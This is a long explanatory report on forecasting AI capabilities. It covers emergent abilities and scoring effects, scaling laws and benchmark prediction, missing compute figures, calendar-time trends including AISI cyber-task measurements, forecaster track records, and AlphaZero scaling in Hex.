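| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems by chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

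These thresholds depend on the model as well as the ability. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's score began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower the thresholds further. Some of the suddenness comes from having so few models to plot. GPT-3's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions differ by a factor of 13 in compute, and those two points don't show how the score rose in between.

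The last row of the table shows how a flat line can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC when given a single worked example. Its developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size with a different design. Google then trained PaLM with about eight times the compute and no such redesign, and PaLM scored well above chance.

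### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. In the table, the error per token halves from one row to the next.

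| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.975 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score in the last column stays near zero and then climbs, without any sudden change inside the model. The three researchers acknowledged that real errors are not independent, but they thought the approximation was close enough to reproduce the published curves.

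"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, the sharp rise became gradual. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict scoring. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match with the right answer and the other requiring the model to give the highest probability to the right multiple-choice option. The paper also deliberately produced apparent emergence in simple networks that reconstruct pictures, by applying a strict pass mark.

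This explanation of the jumps in arithmetic is convincing, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the scores. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the second row of the table has a 31% chance of getting none right, and the model in the first row will almost certainly get none right. An observer could see two zeros and have no reason to expect 36% two rows later. To foresee it, the observer would need to know the probability the model assigned to each correct token and how many tokens have to be right. A developer has both for a benchmark with an answer key. But for a task like breaking into a computer network, there is no single correct text to compare with, and partial success is harder to measure.

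The strict score is often the one that matters in practice, because a program with one wrong token may not run. A model's usefulness for programming can therefore jump even though its accuracy per token improves smoothly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. For six of their BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also noted that scores jumped on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps that could earn partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues responded by using the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had seemed to jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

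Some jumps may remain however the ability is scored. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that smoother measures remove only some of them. In other cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. At a scale where this happens, a forecaster can give only the probability that a run will have the ability.

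### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

A smooth curve can still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find which step in calculating the scores makes them hard to predict.

When a model is given a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. The tester then discards everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and marks the model correct if the right option has the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each step tracked training compute, one question at a time. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the original probability of the correct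 answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, this was true of only 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced the share further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other 0.6 is spread evenly, since each wrong option gets 0.2, but incorrectly if a single wrong option gets all 0.6. A forecaster who knows exactly how likely the correct answer will be therefore still can't tell whether the model will choose it. As models grow, they become better at recognising plausible text, which usually raises the probability of the wrong options as well. For a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied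 by several orders of magnitude.

These fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a shift from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them was close to beating the right answer. The Brier score doesn't restore predictability either, since it also depends on the wrong options. In 2023 it had made LaMDA's jumps look smooth in hindsight, but it had not made the results predictable in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, and left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends.

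*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports an extreme case. Across models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the loss on mathematics questions from MMLU fell by 31% while accuracy stayed at 19–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This would happen if the wrong options gained probability along with the right one. The evidence is weak because it comes from one author, 250 questions and old models. Larger models have since done far better on MMLU.

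### Predicting the score in two steps

Forecasters usually predict a larger model's score in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict the model's loss from its compute, then predict the score from the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) explains that many researchers prefer this to predicting the score directly from compute because loss combines the effects of model size and training data. A small model trained on a lot of data and a large one trained on less can reach the same loss, and when they do, they tend to get similar scores.

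For the second step, researchers often fit an S-shaped curve that starts at the score from guessing and levels off at some maximum. A made-up benchmark with four options per question shows how it behaves. Let the score be

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(20·(L − 1.95)))

where L is the loss in nats. At a loss of 2.3 the score is 25.1%, and at 2.2 it is 25.5%, so small models would look as if they were guessing. At 1.974, the refitted formula's prediction for Chinchilla, the score is 54%. At 1.921, the prediction for ten times the compute, it is 73%. A fall in loss of less than 3% has raised the score by 19 points.

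A steep curve also turns small errors in the predicted loss into large errors in the predicted score. If the loss turned out to be 1.941 instead of 1.921, an error of 1%, the score would be 66% instead of 73%. The two published fits of the Chinchilla formula give losses of 1.921 and 1.974 for the same model, so even a forecaster who knew this curve exactly could be wrong about the score by 19 points.

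In practice nobody knows the curve exactly, and small models' scores of 25.1% and 25.5% don't show where the steep part begins. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Du and colleagues claimed that abilities become predictable only once the loss falls below a certain threshold. If so, a forecaster needs models that already do slightly better than chance, just as OpenAI needed small models that occasionally solved each programming problem.

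### How often the laws fit

Lourie, Hu and Cho tested how many tasks are regular enough for this method. They took 46 tasks, including well-known benchmarks such as BoolQ and HellaSwag, from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of various sizes on several collections of text. For each task, they checked whether the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple exponential transformation of the loss.

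Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, did so. On the other 28, some scores got worse with scale, some rose and then fell, some followed an S-shaped curve with a sudden rise, and some were too noisy to extrapolate or had no visible trend.

Measuring the loss on different text could also reverse a conclusion. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models looked better with one of these loss measurements and the C4 models with the other.

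Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that Gadre's team and a second team had both used. The two teams had trained their models on some of the same text, but differed in network details, question wording and sometimes the number of answer options. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean scaling law in the other's. BoolQ scores showed no apparent trend in the second team's results, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend appeared in the results from Gadre's models, which covered a wider range.

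The 39% figure is the share of tasks that followed a simple law for one set of models. The BoolQ result suggests that some of the other 28 tasks might look regular over a wider range. The three researchers sorted the curves by shape and gave no numerical cut-off, so another team might count differently. They limited their claim to current practice and expected better measurement methods to help. Even so, a forecaster who assumes that a given task will follow a simple law will probably be wrong.

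Gadre's team reported that performance on single tasks could be hard to predict but that the average over dozens of benchmarks followed a clearer trend. This helps explain why Christiano and his critics disagree about the same models. Christiano predicted that usefulness would rise smoothly, and usefulness is something like an average over many tasks. But a warning about one dangerous ability requires a forecast for that ability, and on that point Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument.

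### Newer forecasts and their errors

None of Gadre's 46 tasks required a model to write out a solution, although writing programs and solving mathematical problems are among the abilities people most want to foresee. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied such tasks with Pythia, eight public models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They had each model attempt 128 primary-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems, many times each. They then fitted a formula much like the one OpenAI had used for HumanEval, with a floor added.

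To test the forecasting method, the researchers held out the model trained with the most compute and predicted its GSM8K results from the others. For a single attempt per problem, the forecast was reliable only if the fit included a model within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The typical error was then about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so for a model that solves 5% of problems, the forecast would typically fall between 3.7% and 6.7%. When the fit included only models further below the target, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable. OpenAI reported success over a factor of 1,000, but on problems it had selected and with data that outsiders cannot check.

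The fitted floors are a reason not to extrapolate further. With a single attempt per problem, the floor in the formula for compute is about 2, which would mean that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate on GSM8K above 14%. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a formula that treats parameters and data separately, and its floor of 3.87 puts the limit at 2%. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark, though it worked through the problems step by step, and OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice questions in its training data. Even so, either limit would have been badly wrong as a forecast for language models in general.

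Allowing more attempts makes weak abilities easier to detect. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. With about 100 attempts or more, the compute formula also loses its floor and becomes a pure power law. But the extra attempts did not extend the range of the forecasts. With 10,000 attempts, the team still needed a model within a factor of about 30 of the target.

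They found a more stable relation between the pass rate and the probability that a model assigns to a written-out correct solution. Its constants hardly changed, even when they fitted it only to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the others'. But to use it as a warning, someone would first have to predict that probability for a model that doesn't exist yet, which brings back the two-step problem.

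Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, made the forecasts with a small neural network instead of a formula. The network was trained on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, with scores on 66 tasks recorded during each run. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the scores for the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The S-shaped formula had an average error of 3.56 points, even with the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, as the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

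The network also worked on models unlike those it was trained on, including the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter model that is not a pure transformer. The formula's errors on these models were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar ones.

These errors seem small partly because the scores didn't vary much. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the earlier runs would have given an error of 3.9 points. The formula barely improved on that, with an error of 3.6, while the network was off by 2.0. The warning is also short, because Hu and colleagues predict a run's final results only after a fifth of it is complete. A developer could learn something during training, but not before deciding to pay for the run.

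Lourie and colleagues' 2026 study of small-scale experiments is more encouraging about forecasting from small models, but only for forecasts of loss. Small models seemed erratic largely because few training settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training cut the forecast's squared error by 98%. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics chip, so many laboratories could search carefully for good settings.

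To link loss to ability, Lourie's team relied on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their sizes, designs and training settings differ. A researcher can therefore conclude that a design with lower loss is better, though the team acknowledged that its abilities can still be hard to predict.

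### When the training data changes

Most of these successes depend on keeping the training data the same. OpenAI fitted its loss forecast to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4. The formulas for mathematical problems describe models trained on one collection of text, and the link between loss and ability in the small-scale study holds only for fixed data. The neural forecaster is the main exception, since researchers tested it on runs with text that was not in its own training data, but it needed results from the beginning of each run.

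Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models of the same design on the same sources, including web pages, code and mathematics, and varied only the proportions. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, so no single curve from compute to score could fit both.

Using loss instead of compute still did not fully predict scores. Ge and colleagues found public models of mixed origin that had the same average loss but quite different scores. They attributed this to the averaging, which counts every token equally even though some tokens are much more informative about a given skill than others. They used the results of existing models to learn a weight for each token, so that the weighted loss tracks the score on a particular benchmark. The resulting forecasts had squared errors of around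 0.001, which corresponds to an error of roughly 3 percentage points.

The weights come from existing models' scores, so the method needs a benchmark and some models that can partly do the task. If a developer changes the data mixture for its next model, or adds a long stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining, the old curve from compute to score may no longer apply.

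## What observers outside the laboratories can forecast

The forecasts in the previous section came from people who had a series of smaller models trained in much the same way. Outsiders trying to forecast what a company's next model will do rarely have such a series. They have existing models' scores on public tests, the models' release dates and, for some models, estimates of training compute. They can plot the scores against compute or release date.

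### Scores and estimated compute

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) fitted a single scaling law to about 100 public models without training any. This is difficult because some developers get much more out of a given amount of compute than others. The paper found that a few underlying capabilities account for scores on many different tests, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. After adjusting for this difference, it found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve and were predictable from small models.

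Ruan also used the scores of models such as GPT-4 on simpler tests to predict how well they would perform as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. This can save a lot of testing, but somebody has to build the model first to get its scores on the simpler tests.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied scaling on a much larger scale, using about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. Most of the models had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The researchers asked what score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training.

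The team estimated the 98th percentile score, which only 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. They didn't use the best score because a single result can be an outlier. One model built on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. The team didn't look into the cause, but the model's name includes "Benchmaxx", which suggests it may have been tuned to score well on benchmarks.

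Their curve is S-shaped:

score = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + b·z)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, y₀ is the lowest score, H is the height of the rise, and b cannot be negative, so more compute never lowers the curve. The fit penalised a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th percentile at 10²⁴ FLOP | Fit to later models |
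|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Too low in the earliest test |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in many subjects | 56% | Within 2 points |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in its set | 54% | Too low, and the boundary kept rising |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Within 2 points |
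| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Within 2 points |

The last column comes from a test of whether the curve holds for later models. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. If the curve holds, 98% of the new models should fall on or below it. On four benchmarks, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that.

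A curve drawn far too high would pass this test, because if no new model exceeds the curve, the share is 100%, which is also within 2 points. The team also used a measure that accounts for distance from the curve. Knowing the compute helped only moderately. On later models, the S-curve's error by this measure was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. The S-curve was off by an average of 2.2 points in the share of models below the line within each range of compute, compared with 3.6 points for the flat line.

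The more serious limitation is that the researchers tested the curve only at amounts of compute that both periods had in common, in order "to avoid extrapolation". The extrapolation range, as defined earlier, was therefore at most 1, compared with 1,000 for OpenAI's programming forecast. They showed that, on most of these benchmarks, the same amount of compute produced about the same score in one quarter as in the next. They did not test whether the curve can predict the scores of models larger than any in the data, and an advance warning would usually require such predictions.

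The results seem to hold for more than three months. The team tested another 2,400 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and the best scores still fell below the old curves. The main exceptions were in mathematics.

In mathematics the boundary kept rising even at fixed compute, mostly among models trained with a lot of compute. In a separate analysis by number of parameters, the 98th percentile for 13-billion-parameter models on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this may still be due to compute, because training a model of the same size on more text takes more compute. But post-training also matters much more in mathematics. Models without it come close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but fall far below it on MATH Level 5. A curve plotted only against pretraining compute does not account for improvements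 in later stages.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training or architecture could raise the boundary at fixed compute. They would detect this only once too many new models exceeded the old curve, so the method gives no warning of a new paradigm before it produces such models. Detection could require relatively little testing, since the team recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the testing budget.

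### The missing compute figures

These forecasts assume that outsiders know how much compute went into a model and that compute is still a good guide to the model's ability. Both assumptions have become weaker since 2024.

Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But it probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, as the research organisation Epoch AI explained in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

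This happened because post-training had become a better investment. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training in "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten and get the same performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training produces a model as good as one that cost $200 million to pretrain. OpenAI needed more time, data and experiments to apply the methods at GPT-4.5's scale, so it used them on a smaller model.

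GPT-5 scored 150.0 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, while GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4.5 and the original GPT-4, but anyone forecasting from compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5.

The largest training runs did not reliably produce the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, and GPT-5 was an extreme case of this. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest training runs grew fivefold a year over the same period, or about 56-fold in total.

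Epoch AI expected growth in compute to resume once developers had learned to scale up post-training. But it is no longer clear what should count as a model's training compute. If a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include the compute used to train the larger one.

When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. The estimates are useful for deciding whether a model falls under a regulation that applies above some amount of compute, but they can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores, because they are themselves calculated from scores.

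A blogger's check on GPT-4.5 shows how much the missing compute figures matter. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted benchmark scores to compute for the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. tmychow then extended that relation from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and found GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it. This is encouraging, since the relation came from one company's models and held for another's. But tmychow assumed that GPT-4.5 had used ten times GPT-4's compute, whereas Epoch AI's figures are 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ratio of about three. Epoch estimated GPT-4.5's compute from its benchmark scores, so that figure can't be used to test whether the scores followed the trend.

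Epoch AI does not apply its method to reasoning models, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. Its list of 33 models estimated to have used at least 10²⁵ FLOP gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and includes no model from 2026. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curves to closed models with known or estimated compute, and found that scores rose with compute on a version of GPQA but showed no such pattern on two mathematics tests.

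Outsiders can still estimate total computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity available to five leading developers for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI also estimates that the new capacity chip makers sell worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months, a figure listed in its *Data Insights* in October 2026. But these totals don't show whether a developer spreads its capacity over thousands of experiments or puts much of it into one model.

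### Trends over calendar time

Without compute figures, forecasters can plot the best score so far against the release date and extend the line. This gives them a date, which a scaling law cannot do, but a time trend has no input that an observer can measure before the result. With a scaling law for compute, somebody could watch a company build a data centre, estimate the largest training run it could support, and predict the model's performance before training began. If the company cancelled the project, that forecast would change, while one based on a time trend would stay the same. The slope of a time trend combines the effects of spending and better chips, algorithms and data, so forecasters usually learn that one of these has changed only when a model misses the line.

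Epoch AI's index gives the best example of a trend that has held. Since September 2024, 13 models have set a new record on it, and all of them are within about 2.2 points, or two months of progress, of a straight line that rises by 14 points a year.

Epoch fitted the line to those same models, so their closeness to it is weak evidence that the line can forecast new ones. A fairer check is to fit a line to only the seven records set by October 2025. That line rises by 12.7 points a year and predicts a score of 160.1 eight months later, on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model scored 162.5, which the line doesn't reach until about two months after the release. However, this check uses Epoch's current scores, not the ones a forecaster would have had at the time.

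Extrapolating from the same data can also fail. Before reasoning models, the frontier was rising by only about 6 points a year, and extending that line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, nearly 19 points too low. The trend held until developers moved from broadly similar methods to a new one, and nothing in the older line indicated that a break was coming. Reasoning models are still language models, so this was a smaller change than the new paradigms that Alexander and Byrnes have in mind.

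A single dangerous ability improves less steadily than an average over many benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the longest cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete at least 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

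The two estimates lead to very different forecasts. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, models would have reached eight-hour tasks in early 2029 on the November estimate and in late summer 2027 on the February one. A calculation that starts from a single model is unreliable, but both dates were much too late. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

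AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on individual models. Whichever model it left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That narrow range shows that the past data were consistent, but it could not rule out that the next two models would be different.

AISI said its curve was not a prediction or "a fixed law", and it was unsure whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its tests can't easily settle this, because the longest task takes 12 hours and the best models already solve nearly all the tasks. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, so they understate what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time.

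Outsiders who plot models by name and release date can miss improvements between versions of the same model. In a harder test, models have to attack the institute's two simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete both, which an earlier version had not done.

### How forecasters have done

People can also combine trends with their own judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed experts between 20 November and 20 December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. OpenAI had released the model on 11 December, so a model capable of the score the median expert expected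 by the end of 2030 was available before the survey closed.

This is a striking miss, but the test is small and its problems change. FRI warned that scores on later sets could be lower. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant it solved five. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would still solve five or more about one time in twenty.

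Another group did better in a survey by the website AI Digest. The 421 participants, most with some experience in AI, forecast what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
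| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The starting scores leave out OpenAI's o3, which had already raised FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%, so some of these forecasts predicted less progress than they appear to. Still, people with no access to the laboratories' small runs came close on two benchmarks. They were too high on one and too low on the other two, and their largest error was in cybersecurity. Epoch AI suspected that this error arose partly because some respondents had assumed the test would be hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Many had also expected laboratories to avoid publicising high scores.

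Forecasts about consequences were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during the year, but it did. Many had argued that models would not give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Yet respondents took the danger seriously, with three-quarters putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10%.

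Outsiders have a better basis for forecasting how soon an existing ability will spread. In cybersecurity, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are six to seven months behind closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that gap persists, an outsider who sees a closed model break into a simulated network can expect open-weight models to do the same about half a year later.

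## Scaling laws in board-game agents

All the forecasts discussed so far concern language models, so they can't show whether a different kind of AI would improve as regularly. Agents that learn board games by self-play are a good test case. They learn without human text, researchers can measure their strength precisely, and small games need so little compute that one person can train hundreds of agents. The best-studied method is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone.

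### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network takes a board position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at the moves worth considering. The value estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many simulated continuations. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program averages the estimate into its record of every move that led there. At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest total of

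Q + c · p · √T / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value found after that move so far, p is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the search has hardly tried. Suppose c is 2 and the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.20 and a network probability of 0.6, which gives 0.35. It has tried move B 19 times, with an average of 0.10 and a probability of 0.3, which gives 0.40. The next simulation examines B, even though A looks better so far.

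After the simulations, the program chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one. AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor of AlphaZero, ran 1,600 simulations per move, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way. For every position, it records how often the search tried each move and who won the game. Training then shifts the network's policy towards the search's choices, which are usually better than the policy's own, and its value estimate towards the actual result. A better network makes the next search more accurate, so the next games are better training data. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the training examples also come in a natural order from easy to hard.

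Self-play for Go on the full 19×19 board took roughly 1.5 million hours on Google's AI chips, according to a DeepMind report cited in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026). Finding a scaling law requires hundreds of training runs, so researchers have looked for one in smaller games.

### Why Elo takes the place of loss

AlphaZero also has a loss, but it measures how well the network fits the agent's own games, so researchers can't use it to compare agents.

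Even on a fixed set of test positions, an agent's error doesn't reliably fall as its play improves. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) took Connect Four positions from random games and labeled them with a program that plays perfectly. As the networks grew, they won more games, but the error in their value estimates fell slightly and then rose again. The policy loss fell but stayed far from its minimum, and the smallest agents did worse than a uniform guess over the legal moves.

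Elo doesn't have this problem, and it can reveal a power law. It is a logarithm of a quantity called playing strength, γ:

Elo = 400 · log₁₀ γ

In the Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent is its strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths, so a player three times as strong as its opponent is expected to score 75%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of Elo points, strength is proportional to a power of compute, and the exponent is that number divided by 400. Strength plotted against compute on logarithmic axes is therefore a rising straight line, while the reducible part of a language model's loss is a falling one.

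### Jones's law for Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The University of Alberta's *hex game* page explains that draws are impossible and that the first player can force a win on a board with equal sides. The rules are the same for any board size, which makes Hex useful for studying how difficulty affects learning.

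Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using some 500 hours of graphics-card time in total. For each board, he plotted the best Elo that any agent reached with a given amount of training compute. The best rating stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and stopped at perfect play. The rising part fits

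Elo = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · b − 4,400

where C is training compute in FLOP and b is the number of cells along one side. Perfect play has a rating of 0, and random play has a rating of 570 − 270 · b. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 500 Elo.

Perfect play corresponds to a rating of 0. On the 9×9 board, this gives log₁₀ C = (430 × 9 + 4,400) / 510 = 16.2, so perfect play needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of compute. Each extra cell along the side multiplies the compute needed by 10^(430/510), or about 7. Here are the results for several boards, including 11×11, which is larger than any board in the study.

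| Board | Rating of random play | Compute to start beating random play | Compute for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 7.0 × 10¹² FLOP |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 8.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| 11×11 (extrapolated) | −2,400 | 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP | 8.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

Perfect play on the 11×11 board should take about 49 times as much compute as on the 9×9 board. An agent trained with only enough compute for perfect play on the 9×9 board would be 860 points short of perfect play on the 11×11 board and would score less than 1% against a perfect opponent.

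The factor of 49 is uncertain. Jones also fitted the formula to ratings from a second method of evaluating the agents, and those constants imply a factor of 9.6 per step instead of 7, or about 93 for the two steps to 11×11. A forecaster could probably accept a twofold difference, but over the ten steps to a 19×19 board, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 25.

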